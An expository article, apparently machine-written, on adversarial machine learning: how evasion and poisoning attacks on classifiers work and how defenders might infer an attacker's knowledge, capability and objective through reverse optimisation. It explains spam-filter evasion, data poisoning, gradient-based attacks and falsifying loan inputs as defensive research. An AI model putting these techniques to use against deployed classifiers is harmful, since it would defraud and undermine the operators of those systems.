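# Inferring an attacker's knowledge, capability and objective from an observed attack on a machine-learning model

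## Attacks on learned models and the three parts of an attacker

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people attack systems that learn from data, and of how to defend those systems. In most of this work, researchers assume a certain attacker, compute the damage that attacker could do, and build a defence. In a smaller body of work, researchers start from an attack that has already happened and try to infer what the attacker believed about the system, what the attacker could change, and what the attacker wanted.

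A learned model turns an input into an output using numbers fitted to examples. Suppose a spam filter adds up a weight for each word in an email: +3 for "winner", +2 for "free", −2 for "meeting", −2 for "invoice" and zero for anything unfamiliar. It blocks every email that scores 3 or more. An email containing "winner" and "free" scores 5 and is blocked. If the sender writes "w1nner" instead, the score drops to 2 and the email gets through. Keeping both words but adding "meeting" and "invoice" also gets the email through, with a score of 1. A human reader would take much the same message from all three emails.

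*Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by Biggio and Roli (2017), reports that real spammers have used both tricks. It dates the field's first research to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get spam past additive filters. The field drew wider attention about ten years later, when Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for people to notice could make deep neural networks misclassify images.

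The defender runs the model, and the attacker alters an input to change the model's output. The clean input is the input before the attacker alters it, and the perturbation is the altered input minus the clean input.

### Deployment and training

The spammer above works around the filter without changing it, but other attackers corrupt the data from which a model learns. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes one such attack on SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter. The attacker sends emails containing a whole dictionary of ordinary words. Once the filter retrains on those emails as examples of spam, it counts ordinary words as evidence of spam and starts to block the victim's legitimate mail. The victim may well switch the filter off, which lets the spammer's advertisements through. In tests with 10,000 training messages, a small percentage of attack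 emails was enough to do serious harm.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls these deployment-time and training-time attacks in its current taxonomy (NIST, 2025). Older papers use "exploratory" and "causative" for roughly the same division, and the main attacks of each kind are commonly called "evasion" and "poisoning", respectively. Work on inferring attackers' characteristics has so far dealt mostly with deployment-time attacks. *Identifying Adversary Characteristics from an Observed Attack* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) is the most general attempt, but it considers only deployment-time attackers and leaves training-time ones to future work.

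### Knowledge, capability and objective

Choi and colleagues describe an attacker by three things:

- Knowledge (K) is the model that the attacker believes the defender is using.
- Capability (C) is the set of changes to the input that the attacker can make.
- The objective (O) is the quantity that the attacker tries to make as large as possible.

For the spammer, K is a guess at the filter's word weights, C is control over the email's wording, and O might be the chance of reaching the inbox. Given all three, finding the best attack is an optimisation problem. Choi and colleagues want to solve the inverse problem of finding values of K, C and O that would explain a perturbation the defender has observed.

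They attribute the division to a "classical taxonomy". It does derive from earlier work, but more loosely than that suggests. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, sorted attacks along three axes with different names and partly different content. Influence separates attacks on training data from the rest. Specificity runs from attacks on one chosen input to attacks on any input. Security violation distinguishes letting bad inputs through (integrity) from causing so many errors that the system becomes useless (availability). Knowledge is not one of the axes, although the paper discusses what an attacker might find out by probing.

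Huang and colleagues, who include three of the 2006 authors, came closer to a three-part model. They kept the axes, treated influence as describing the attacker's capability and specificity as describing the attacker's intention, and added privacy to the list of violations. They also discussed the attacker's capabilities and knowledge separately. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in a journal in 2014) makes the three-part model explicit. It assumes that the attacker acts rationally towards a goal, with some knowledge of the classifier and some capability to manipulate data, and derives the optimal attack from those assumptions.

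NIST uses similar terms. It classifies attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's "goals and objectives", capabilities and knowledge of the learning process. But it defines capabilities and knowledge slightly differently. NIST's capabilities are control over or access to training data, training labels, the model, test data or source code, plus the ability to send queries. Choi and colleagues' C is narrower, covering only the set of perturbations open to the attacker. Their K requires more detail than NIST's knowledge category, because NIST grades how much an attacker knows, whereas K is the content of the attacker's belief, right or wrong. For example, a spammer who is wrongly sure that "invoice" is a suspicious word still has a definite K.

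There is some reason to doubt the assumption that attackers are rational optimisers. NIST cites a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector of phishing webpages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, with no sign of formal optimisation. Choi and colleagues partly allow for this by treating the observed attack as a noisy version of the best one, but it is less clear whether that covers an attacker who blurs a logo without trying to find the best attack.

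### What the attacker knows about the model

An attacker with full access, usually called white-box access, has the model's architecture and parameters. They can directly compute how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output, then alter the parts that affect it most. Researchers often assume white-box access because it is the worst case for the defender.

An attacker with only query access sends inputs and observes the outputs. If the system returns confidence scores, the attacker can try small variations of an input to estimate the effect of each change. If it returns only a label, the attacker can still trace the boundary where the label changes. According to NIST, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

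The remaining route is to build a substitute model. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, work dating from 2013) describes how. The attacker collects data similar to the defender's, such as spam and legitimate emails from another source, labels it, ideally by querying the defender's model, and trains a classifier on it. The attacker then computes the attack on this substitute, to which they have full access, and sends the result to the real target. Such attacks often transfer, apparently because different models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries.

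The source model is the model on which an attacker computes the attack. When inferring the attacker's traits from an attack, the source model matters more than the model under attack, because the perturbation exploits the source model's weak points. If the source model was a substitute, the perturbation is evidence about that substitute, and about the defender's own model only to the extent that the two agree.

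Biggio and Roli point out that even "black-box" attackers, who start with query access or less, must at least know what task the model performs and roughly which features it uses. For example, padding a malicious program with code that never runs won't help it evade a detector that monitors what programs do when they run. A failed attack of this sort would be quite informative about K.

### What the attacker can change

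The attacker's problem would be trivial without limits on the perturbation, since a spammer could send a different, innocent email. The limits represent what the altered input must satisfy to remain useful to the attacker. For example, the message must still sell something, the malware must still run, or a person must not notice the change. A common limit is a maximum distance between the altered input and the clean one. For spam, Biggio, Corona and colleagues suggest capping the number of words the sender may alter.

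For numerical inputs, two forms of limit come up repeatedly in work on attacker inference. A box limit gives each feature its own range. If α is the perturbation and αᵢ its value for feature i, the attacker must keep

lᵢ ≤ αᵢ ≤ uᵢ

for every i. In image research the range is often the same for every pixel, so that no pixel may change by more than some small amount. The ranges can also differ, and then they record practical facts. Malware authors who hide code in PDF files can add content but cannot feasibly remove it, so the lower limits are zero. The sender of an email controls its text but has no control over the information that mail relays add on the way, so for those features both limits are zero.

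A box treats each feature separately, and some changes are only plausible together. Take a credit-scoring model whose inputs include declared income and declared tax paid. An applicant who inflates both may escape notice, while one who raises the income and lowers the tax invites questions. A Mahalanobis limit captures this by making the permitted size of a change depend on its direction:

√(αᵀCα) ≤ c

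Here C is a positive definite matrix that weights feature changes according to their direction, and c is the attacker's budget. (The matrix C is one part of the attacker's capability, which is also written C.) Suppose there are two features, the matrix has diagonal entries of 1 and off-diagonal entries of −0.9, and the budget is 1. The attacker can then raise both features by about 2.2 units each, but can raise one and lower the other by only about 0.5 units each. If the off-diagonal entries were zero, the attacker could change the features by the same amount in either case.

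This second form is more realistic but harder for the defender to infer, because it has more parameters. A box in d dimensions has 2d parameters, and a symmetric matrix has d(d+1)/2. With 30 features, the box has 60 and the matrix has 465, but a single perturbation supplies only 30 numbers.

### Pushing and pulling

Attackers also differ in what they want from the output. Some want to push it as far as possible from its original value, wherever it ends up, while others want to pull it towards a particular result. Choi and colleagues call these "repulsive" and "attractive" attacks. A vandal who wants to discredit a lender's credit model is content if a score of 650 comes out as 400 or 850, but a loan applicant wants the score to go up. The distinction nearly disappears for a model with only two possible labels, because pushing an email away from "spam" is the same as pulling it towards "not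 spam". With a thousand image classes the difference is large, and the choice of target is probably the most interesting thing a defender could learn.

The usual words for this are "untargeted" and "targeted", which NIST uses for evasion attacks. They can confuse readers of older papers, because in Barreno and colleagues' taxonomy a targeted attack is one aimed at particular inputs, such as one person's email, whatever error results. Biggio and Roli avoid the clash by using "error-generic" and "error-specific" instead.

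### What the defender sees, and why it matters

The defender has their own model and the input that arrived. Choi and colleagues state that this input is the only thing the defender reliably knows. The attacker's source model, limits and target are hidden. The clean input is usually hidden too, and without it the defender cannot compute the perturbation. An operator who receives an email containing "meeting" cannot directly tell whether the sender added the word to fool the filter or actually wants a meeting.

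Choi and colleagues' method nevertheless starts from an observed perturbation, so it assumes the defender has the clean input. It also assumes that the defender knows the general form of the attacker (say, box limits and a target class) and lacks only the values. These assumptions are generous but not absurd, since a defender might hold an archived copy of a tampered file. Even then, one attack can be consistent with many different attackers. The sender who wrote "w1nner" and left "free" alone may have been able to make only one change, or may have thought "free" was harmless.

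Inferring these things is still worth trying because most defences depend on a guess about the attacker. Adversarial training, which NIST considers among the most promising defences, generates attacks during training and teaches the model the correct answer for each. The defender therefore has to decide what the attacker knows, can change and wants. There is no particular reason to expect a model hardened against faint changes to every pixel to withstand the printed spectacle frames with which Sharif and colleagues fooled face-recognition systems. The defender can't just prepare for every attacker, because adversarial training tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. NIST notes a history of defences that did well against weak attackers in their designers' tests and then failed against stronger ones.

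Defenders can replace some of their guesswork about an attacker with evidence from observed attacks. Barreno and colleagues remarked in 2006 that detecting an attack gives information about the adversary's capabilities, which could help in revising the defence, but they did not develop a method for extracting that information.

### DARPA's RED programme

In July 2020, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, invited proposals for an effort called Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED). The official notice, reprinted in SAM Daily's *Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED)* (2020), covers both attacks on machine-learning models and falsified images, video, audio and text meant to deceive people. DARPA wanted techniques that would automatically identify the "toolchain" behind an attack, the set of tools and processes that produced it, partly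 because this might help identify the adversary. The first phase was to produce the identification algorithms, and the second was to produce searchable databases of toolchains. Military Aerospace (2020) reported that longer-term aims included learning a tool's signature from only a few attacks and grouping unfamiliar attacks into families.

RED gave its name to a research area. A monograph by Yao, Guo and colleagues includes in that area recovering pixel-level perturbations, inferring facts about the victim model from adversarial examples, and studying generated images. Much of this work is about identifying the tool that made an attack. That is a different question from what the attacker knew, could do and wanted, since two people can use the same software with quite different aims.

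According to Route Fifty's *Reverse-engineering deception-based attacks* (2020), DARPA reasoned that a slightly modified public toolchain suggests an attacker with enough skill to adapt existing tools, while a wholly unfamiliar one may point to high skill and considerable resources. Inferring skill from tools in this way seems reasonable, but simple tools seem to be weak evidence of low skill. The phishing attackers who cropped and blurred their images may have been amateurs, or experts who saw no need for anything more sophisticated. DARPA also warned that real toolchains may include tools meant to hide the deception.

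## How knowledge, capability and objective produce an attack

To reason back from a perturbation to an attacker, a defender first needs to know which perturbation each possible attacker would make. Computing this is the forward problem. Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026), in *SHERLOC*, the later and retitled version of *Identifying Adversary Characteristics from an Observed Attack*, write it as

best α = argmax g_O(f_K, x, α), over all α in A_C

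Here x is the clean input, f_K is the model given by K, A_C is the set of perturbations that C allows, and g_O is the gain, a number measuring how well a perturbation serves the attacker's objective. "Argmax" means the perturbation with the largest gain.

The spam filter from earlier gives "winner" +3 and "free" +2 and blocks any email scoring 3 or more. Suppose a sender's email contains both words and the sender can disguise only one. If they know the weights, they write "w1nner", the score falls to 2 and the email gets through. If they mix up the two weights, they write "fr3e", the score falls only to 3 and the filter blocks the email. The sender chooses which word to disguise based only on the weights they believe the filter uses, even though the success of the attack depends on the real ones.

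In the usual version of the forward problem, which Vorobeychik gives in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attacker brings the prediction as close as possible to a target while keeping the size of the change to the input under a limit. The attacker can instead look for the smallest change that achieves the target. The choice affects what the defender sees. An attacker who wants the largest effect within a limit will usually make the largest change allowed, while one who wants the smallest change that works stops as soon as the output flips.

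### Linear models

There is an exact formula for one family of attackers. Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2017) proved it in *Explicit Defense Actions Against Test-Set Attacks*, which works out how a defender should prepare for the worst possible attack. They assumed that the attacker knows the model, and they measured damage by the defender's loss. Choi and colleagues replaced the model with the attacker's beliefs about it, and the defender's loss with the attacker's aims.

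The model takes d features and returns q numbers by multiplying the input by a matrix: f(x) = Mx. Each row of M holds the weights for one output. M is the attacker's version of the model, so it represents K. The attacker wants to shift the outputs as far as possible, and the shift is

M(x + α) − Mx = Mα

The gain is the weighted size of that shift, (Mα)ᵀW(Mα). The q-by-q matrix W represents O and is positive definite, so any nonzero shift has a positive gain. The diagonal entries of W set how much the attacker values movement in each output, and the off-diagonal entries reward moving outputs in the same direction or in opposite directions. The capability is the Mahalanobis limit from the previous section, √(αᵀCα) ≤ c.

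The solution turns both weighted sizes into ordinary lengths:

1. Factor W as VᵀV, which is possible for any positive definite matrix. V acts as a kind of square root of W, and the gain becomes ‖VMα‖², the squared length of the vector VMα.
2. Factor C as GᵀG in the same way. The limit becomes ‖Gα‖ ≤ c.
3. Define z = Gα/c, so that α = cG⁻¹z. The limit is now ‖z‖ ≤ 1, and the gain is c²‖VMG⁻¹z‖².
4. Find the vector of length 1 that the matrix VMG⁻¹ stretches most. Linear algebra has a standard answer, the top right singular vector of that matrix, written s₁.

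Converting back to the original features gives

α = cG⁻¹s₁

The matrix VMG⁻¹ turns a sphere into an ellipsoid, and s₁ is the direction on the sphere that it maps to the ellipsoid's longest axis. K, C and O enter the matrix through M, G and V respectively. The budget c changes the perturbation's size but not its direction. Doubling c doubles every entry of the perturbation and quadruples the gain.

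The clean input x does not appear in the formula because it cancels when the attacker subtracts the old output from the new one, so this attacker makes the same change to every input. The sign is arbitrary, since α and −α shift the outputs by equal amounts in opposite directions, with the same gain. If two singular values tie for the largest, there are infinitely many best attacks.

### A worked example

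Let M and C both be the 2-by-2 identity matrix, so that the model returns its two inputs unchanged and the attacker can make any change of length up to 1. Let

W = [[5, 2], [2, 2]]

The gain is 5α₁² + 4α₁α₂ + 2α₂², which equals (2α₁ + α₂)² + α₁² + α₂². The limit caps the sum of the last two terms at 1, so the attacker should make 2α₁ + α₂ as large as possible by moving in the direction (2, 1). Scaled to length 1, the attack is (0.894, 0.447) or its negative, with a gain of 6. Changing only the first feature would give a gain of 5, and raising one feature while lowering the other by the same amount would give only 1.5. The general formula gives the same result, because when M and G equal the identity, s₁ is the eigenvector of W with the largest eigenvalue, which is 6.

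Changing the attacker's capability changes the attack. If a change to the first feature counts twice as much toward the attacker's limit as an equal change to the second, C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. The best attack becomes (0.285, 0.822), which mostly changes the second feature, even though the attacker still values the first output more.

A mistaken belief also changes the attack. With the original C, an attacker who wrongly thinks that the model doubles the second feature chooses (0.570, 0.822) and expects a gain of 10.8. The actual gain is 4.8, compared with 6 if the belief had been correct. Some changes to K, C and O leave the attack at exactly (0.894, 0.447), which causes many of the problems discussed in later sections.

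Alfeld and colleagues use a more realistic running example, a forecaster who predicts stock prices. Friday's forecast is 1.5 times Thursday's price minus Wednesday's, and Saturday's forecast applies the same rule one day later. So

M = [[−1, 1.5], [−1.5, 1.25]]

With W and C equal to the identity and a budget of 1, the best attack lowers Wednesday's price by 0.68 and raises Thursday's by 0.74, which raises Friday's forecast by about 1.8 and Saturday's by about 1.9. The opposite changes are equally effective and lower the forecasts by the same amounts. The rule extrapolates trends, so the attacker fakes a steeper one. The best attack is the same whether the stock trades at 10 or 1,000.

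Alfeld and colleagues represent a feature the attacker cannot change by putting zeros in the matching row and column of G⁻¹. In the same example, if the forecaster independently checks Thursday's price, the attacker can alter only Wednesday's, and the total squared shift in the forecasts falls from 6.9 to 3.25. If the forecaster checks Wednesday's price instead, the shift falls to 3.8.

### When the clean input matters after all

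When the attacker wants to pull the outputs to a target t instead of pushing them away, the best change depends on the clean input x, because it depends on the distance between Mx and t.

In *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Maurya, Barik and Honorio (2022) study attackers who maximise the model's error against the true answer. For linear regression with one output, the best attack pushes the prediction further in whichever direction it is already wrong. The perturbation has the same form for every input, but its sign depends on the input and the true answer.

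A defender who sees perturbations that vary from input to input can't conclude that the attacker's model is non-linear, because the attack's constraints and objective can also cause this variation. In image attacks, the altered pixels usually have to stay between black and white, so the attacker cannot brighten a pixel that is already white. An attacker who wants the smallest change that flips a decision also has to move an input near the decision boundary less than one far from it.

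### Two classes, with a limit on each feature

The formula works because the gain and the limit are both quadratic. If the limit is instead a box, with a separate range for each feature, Alfeld and colleagues point out that maximising a quadratic gain is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. With a single output, though, a box is easier to handle than a quadratic limit.

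A two-class logistic model computes a score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, and converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. A higher score always means a higher probability, so an attacker who wants to raise the probability only has to raise the score. The perturbation adds w₁α₁ + w₂α₂ + … to it. Each term involves one feature, and the limits on one feature don't affect the others, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately:

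- If the believed weight wᵢ is positive, set αᵢ to its upper limit uᵢ.
- If wᵢ is negative, set αᵢ to its lower limit lᵢ.
- If wᵢ is zero, any permitted value will do.

The attacker swaps the limits to lower the probability. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) gives essentially this argument for the case where every feature has the same limit in both directions.

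Suppose a loan applicant believes that a lender's model gives income a weight of 0.8, existing debt −1.2 and years at the current address 0.3. In suitable units, the applicant can change stated income by −1 to 2 and stated debt by −0.5 to 1. The lender checks addresses, so the applicant can't change that feature. The best attack raises stated income by 2 and lowers stated debt by 0.5, which adds 2.2 to the score. If the score was −1, the model's probability of repayment rises from 27% to 77%. The sizes of the weights don't affect the choice, so an applicant who thought income had a weight of 8 would make the same changes.

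A vandal with the same beliefs and limits, who wants to move the probability as far as possible in either direction, would choose between that attack and (−1, 1, 0), which lowers the score by 2. For the applicant at 27%, raising the score moves the probability further. For an applicant whose score is 1, a probability of 73%, raising the score adds only 23 percentage points, while lowering it takes off 46. So the vandal's choice between the two fixed perturbations depends on the clean input.

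Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explain in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* why changes too small to notice can do so much damage. If n features can each change by up to the same amount, ε, and the weights have an average magnitude of m, an attacker can move the score by up to εmn. With 1,000 features, an ε of 0.01 and an average weight magnitude of 0.5, the score can move by 5. They tested this on a logistic model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Moving every pixel by a quarter of its range, in the direction set by the sign of its weight, raised the error rate to 99%.

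The shape of the limit leaves a strong mark on the attack. Maurya and colleagues prove a formula that covers any norm, meaning any standard way of measuring the size of a change. Applied to the applicant's three weights, with all three features now open to change, it gives:

| Limit on the perturbation | Best attack | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|
| No feature changes by more than 1 | (1, −1, 1) | 2.3 |
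| Overall length is at most 1 | (0.54, −0.81, 0.20) | 1.5 |
| Absolute changes add up to at most 1 | (0, −1, 0) | 1.2 |

Three attackers with the same beliefs and aim but different limits on their changes would act differently. The first would alter every feature equally, the second would alter features in proportion to their weights, and the third would put the whole change into one feature. Researchers often choose the kind of limit for convenience. According to Vorobeychik, early security research favoured the second and third kinds while computer vision favours the first and second, largely because of different conventions rather than any analysis of real threats. A defender who assumes the wrong kind of limit could easily misread the attack as evidence of odd beliefs.

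### Polynomials and neural networks

The clean input stays in the problem once the model is non-linear. Take a degree-2 polynomial, f(x) = xᵀAx + bᵀx, with A symmetric. A perturbation changes the output by

(2Ax + b)ᵀα + αᵀAα

The first part looks like a linear model, but its weights, 2Ax + b, depend on x. Suppose a model's score is the product of two features, and an attacker who wants to raise it can change each feature by up to 0.5. Given the input (3, 1), the attacker should raise both features, which takes the score from 3 to 5.25. Given (−3, 1), an attacker with the same knowledge, capability and objective should raise the first feature and lower the second, which takes the score from −3 to −1.25.

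The best attack also becomes much harder to find. Awasthi and colleagues show that finding it is NP-hard for degree-2 polynomials with a limit on each feature. They give an efficient algorithm that finds an attack which gains at least as much as the best permitted one, but this attack may exceed the limits by a factor that grows slowly with the number of features.

There is no general formula for the best attack on a neural network either, so attackers search for one. The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step. The attacker computes the gradient, which measures how a tiny change to each feature would affect the model's error, and moves every feature by the full ε in the direction that increases the error. This gives the exact best attack on the two-class logistic model but only an approximation for a neural network, because the method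 treats the network as linear around the clean input.

Projected gradient descent, a common stronger method, repeats the process in smaller steps. After each step, the attacker moves the input back inside the permitted limits if it has left them, then computes a new gradient from there. The search may still settle on a perturbation that no small adjustment would improve, even though a much better one exists.

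Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, measured how far such attacks fall short. They ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on image classifiers, each with the same amount of computation, and compared the size of the changes needed to cause an error. An attack would score 100 if it always matched the smallest successful change found by any implementation, but none did. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the best attack under a uniform limit per pixel scored 97.6 and the fast gradient sign method scored 62.9. These scores may be too high, since the true smallest change could be smaller than any that the implementations found.

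Two attackers with the same knowledge, capability and objective can produce quite different perturbations if they use different software, even when they use the same method. One refined version of projected gradient descent scored 90.9 in its original code but only 26 in a popular software library, on the same images and with the same measure of perturbation size. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to the library's default setting, which restarted the search from five random points instead of one, so the search ran out of computation before trying smaller perturbations.

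If an attack tool falls short because of its settings, it will probably do so in a similar way each time, and a defender could mistake that pattern for a sign of what the attacker believed or wanted.

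## Searching for the attacker whose best attack matches the observed one

In reverse optimisation, a defender who can compute the best attack for any given attacker works backwards from an observed attack. They guess the attacker's knowledge, capability and objective (K, C and O), compute the best attack for that guess, compare it with the observed perturbation, and adjust the guess until the two roughly agree. In their March 2026 paper, Choi and colleagues weigh the match against the defender's prior beliefs about the attacker. The version in their later paper, SHERLOC, leaves those beliefs out of its basic formula and adds up the mismatches over several attacks.

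### Balancing the match against the prior

In the March version, the defender chooses K, C and O to maximise

λ log P(K, C, O) + log P(α_obs | α_opt)

Here α_obs is the observed perturbation and α_opt is the candidate attacker's best attack. The prior, P(K, C, O), is how plausible the defender found the candidate before seeing the attack. The second probability is how likely the observed attack would be if the candidate were the true attacker. The weight of the prior is set by λ.

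The second term needs some account of how attackers go wrong. Choi and colleagues assume that the observed attack equals the best attack plus Gaussian noise, so small errors are common and large ones rare. If the noise has the same variance σ² in every feature, then apart from a constant

log P(α_obs | α_opt) = −‖α_obs − α_opt‖² / (2σ²)

So a candidate scores well if its best attack lies close to the observed one.

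Take a lender who wants to know how far a loan applicant could overstate their income without getting caught. The applicant wants the highest possible score and thinks income counts in their favour, so their best attack is to overstate it by the full limit, u. Before reading the application, the lender thought u was about 2, with a standard deviation of 1. The applicant overstated their income by 3, and the noise also has a standard deviation of 1. The lender should then choose the u that minimises

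λ(u − 2)² + (u − 3)²

which is u = (2λ + 3)/(λ + 1). With λ = 1 the estimate is 2.5, halfway between the prior and the observation. With λ = 0.1 it is 2.91, and with λ = 10 it is 2.09.

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary Bayesian reasoning, and the search selects the most probable attacker given the prior and the attack. A smaller λ discounts the prior. If the prior is Gaussian, setting λ to 0.1 has the same effect as multiplying the prior's variance by ten. Only the product λσ² affects which attacker the search selects, so doubling λ gives the same answer as doubling the assumed variance of the attackers' noise, σ².

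When the method allows for noise, an observed attack that is slightly worse than optimal makes the true attacker only slightly less probable. A defender who required the attack to be exactly optimal would have to reject the true attacker over a rounding error. Cinà and colleagues' benchmark showed that even good attack software regularly misses the best attack.

Gaussian noise is still a crude model of human or software error. It is as likely to push the attack one way as the other, whereas a badly configured tool tends to fall short in the same way every time. Assuming Gaussian noise can also produce impossible answers. With λ = 0.1, the lender concludes that the applicant could overstate their income by at most 2.91, although the applicant has just overstated it by 3. Choi and colleagues remark in the later version that the attacker was clearly capable of the observed attack, but the formula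 above does not enforce this.

### One search inside another

Reverse optimisation consists of two nested problems. The outer problem is to find the best-scoring attacker. The inner problem is to find a given attacker's best attack, which is the forward problem from the previous section. The defender has to solve the inner problem to score each candidate attacker.

With a gradient method, the procedure is as follows:

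1. Choose starting values for K, C and O, such as the centre of the prior.
2. Compute the best attack for that attacker.
3. Score the attacker by how well this attack matches the observed one and how plausible the attacker is under the prior.
4. Work out how the score would change if each parameter of the attacker changed slightly.
5. Move the parameters a little in the direction that improves the score.
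6. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds or when the score no longer improves.

In the March experiments, Choi and colleagues ran Adam, a standard gradient method that adapts the step size for each parameter, for 5,000 rounds.

Step 4 is the awkward step because the match depends on the attacker's parameters only through the best attack, while the prior term depends on them directly. The defender therefore has to know how the best attack would change if the attacker's beliefs, goals or capabilities were slightly different.

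### The linear case

For the linear attacker of the previous section, a formula gives the best attack, so the defender doesn't need an inner search. The attacker believes the model is M, has the limit √(αᵀCα) ≤ c, and weighs shifts in the outputs by W. Suppose the defender has Gaussian priors for M, C and W, centred on M₀, C₀ and W₀. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a constant minus a multiple of the squared distance from its centre. If the priors and the noise all have a variance of 1, maximising the March objective therefore means minimising

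‖α_obs − α_opt‖² + λ(‖M − M₀‖² + ‖C − C₀‖² + ‖W − W₀‖²)

where the squared size of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries. Choi and colleagues use the defender's own model as M₀. In other words, the defender starts by assuming that the attacker knows the model and moves away from that assumption only if the attack gives them reason to.

The budget c doesn't need a search either. The best linear attack uses the whole budget, so an observed attack close to the best one must have a size close to the budget. For each candidate C, Choi and colleagues therefore set

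c = √(α_obsᵀ C α_obs)

This also guarantees that the observed attack falls within the candidate's limits, unlike in the lender's case. However, the defender infers only the budget the attacker used. An attacker who could have made changes twice as large but held back, perhaps to avoid attention, looks the same as one with half the budget.

The defender then computes the candidate's attack as α_opt = cG⁻¹s₁. The defender must keep C and W positive definite throughout, and can do so by searching over their factors G and V instead.

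The worked example from the previous section shows what the search does. The attacker's W is [[5, 2], [2, 2]], and the defender sees the attack (0.894, 0.447). To keep things simple, suppose the defender knows everything about the attacker except the off-diagonal entry of W, here called b, which sets how much the attacker wants the two outputs to move together. The defender can try several values:

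| Candidate b | Best attack | Distance from the observed attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0.46 |
| 1 | (0.957, 0.290) | 0.17 |
| 2 | (0.894, 0.447) | 0 |
| 3 | (0.851, 0.526) | 0.09 |

Without the prior, the search finds the correct value of 2. If the defender's prior for b is centred on 0 and λ is 0.01, a penalty of 0.01b² is added to the squared distance, and the estimate drops to about 1.4. The attack for that value is (0.93, 0.37), which is 0.08 from the observed one. So even a light prior can move the estimate well away from the true value while hardly affecting the match, because the attack isn't very sensitive to b in this range.

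The arbitrary sign of the linear attack can also make the true attacker look like a very poor match. If the attacker used (0.894, 0.447) and the defender's software returns (−0.894, −0.447), the distance between them is 2. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021), a review of methods for inferring the problem that a decision-maker was solving, defines the mismatch as the distance to the nearest of the best solutions. For the linear attacker, the defender would try both signs and keep the closer match.

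### Logistic models and neural networks

With a neural network, no formula gives the best attack, so step 2 requires its own search. Choi and colleagues recompute the inner attack at every outer step, for logistic models as well as neural networks, because an attack computed for the previous candidate may be a poor one for the next. If each inner search took 40 gradient steps, 5,000 outer steps would need 200,000 gradient steps to analyse one observed attack. The defender also has to work out how changing the attacker's parameters would affect the result of the inner search, usually by differentiating through its steps.

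A gradient method cannot search for the attacker's target class directly, because it improves a guess in small steps and there are no small steps between "cat" and "dog". The defender could run a separate search for every class, which is feasible with three classes but takes a lot of computation with a thousand. Choi and colleagues instead replace the class with logits, one adjustable number per class. The softmax function converts logits into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The search can then shift weight gradually from one class to another, and at the end the defender takes the class with the largest logit as the target.

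This makes the search possible but not necessarily easy. While the weight is still spread over several classes, the candidate is an attacker who partly targets each of them, and their best attack may look nothing like that of an attacker with a single target.

Beliefs can be even harder to infer with a gradient method. In the two-class logistic model with a separate range for each feature, the best attack depends only on the signs of the believed weights, so changing a weight's size without changing its sign does not affect the match. The gradient therefore comes only from the prior, which pulls the weight towards the defender's own model. If the weight crosses zero, the attacked feature jumps from one limit of its range to the other. This can greatly improve the match, but the gradient before the crossing does not reflect that improvement.

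Chan and colleagues report that such jumps are common in inverse optimisation. In their illustration, an infinitesimal change in the decision-maker's objective moves the nearest optimal solution from one corner of the permitted region to another. They also note that fitting by distance is NP-hard for convex forward problems in general. Aswani and colleagues propose one remedy, which is to relax the optimality conditions slightly so that the fitted solution only has to be nearly optimal. In attacker inference, this would mean comparing the observed attack with each candidate's closest nearly optimal attack.

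### The March experiment

Choi and colleagues ran 100 trials of the March version on each of three types of model. In each trial, they drew a true attacker from around the prior and set λ to 0.1. They measured error as the difference between the inferred attacker's attack and the true attacker's, and calculated how much the search had reduced that error relative to the defender's prior guess.

| Model | Median reduction in error | Trials with an improvement |
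|---|---|---|
| Linear | 99.14% | 91% |
| Logistic | 13.35% | 66% |
| Neural network | 25.25% | 84% |

If the prior guess had an error of 2, the median reduction would leave an error of about 0.02 for a linear model, 1.73 for a logistic model and 1.5 for a neural network. The method works very well when a formula gives the best attack and rather poorly otherwise. In about a third of the logistic trials, the defender would have done at least as well by ignoring the attack. A defender could avoid some of these failures by keeping the prior guess unless the new candidate matches the observed attack better.

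The search must be missing good candidates or giving them low scores, since at least one good match exists, the true attacker. A shortage of evidence is unlikely to explain the weaker results. A single attack is weak evidence of which attacker made it, but that should make the attack easier to match, because many candidates would fit.

Several things probably contribute. The inner search may return a mediocre attack for the right attacker, causing the defender to reject that attacker. The flat stretches and jumps described above give the outer search little guidance. The prior may also hinder the search, because a λ of 0.1 can have quite different effects in models with different numbers of parameters. The results don't show how much each of these matters. Rerunning the trials with the search starting from the true attacker would help. If the search stayed there, the problem would be finding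 the right region, and if it drifted away, the problem would be the scoring.

The linear result is also easy to misread, because its error compares attacks, not parameters. An attacker whose W is [[50, 20], [20, 20]] makes exactly the same attack as the one in the worked example, so a defender who inferred that W would have an error of zero even though every entry was wrong by a factor of ten. In the later version, Choi and colleagues call matching the attack reconstruction and finding the attacker's parameters recovery. The March experiment measured reconstruction. They also prove, as the next section explains, that a single attack on a linear model is never enough to identify the attacker.

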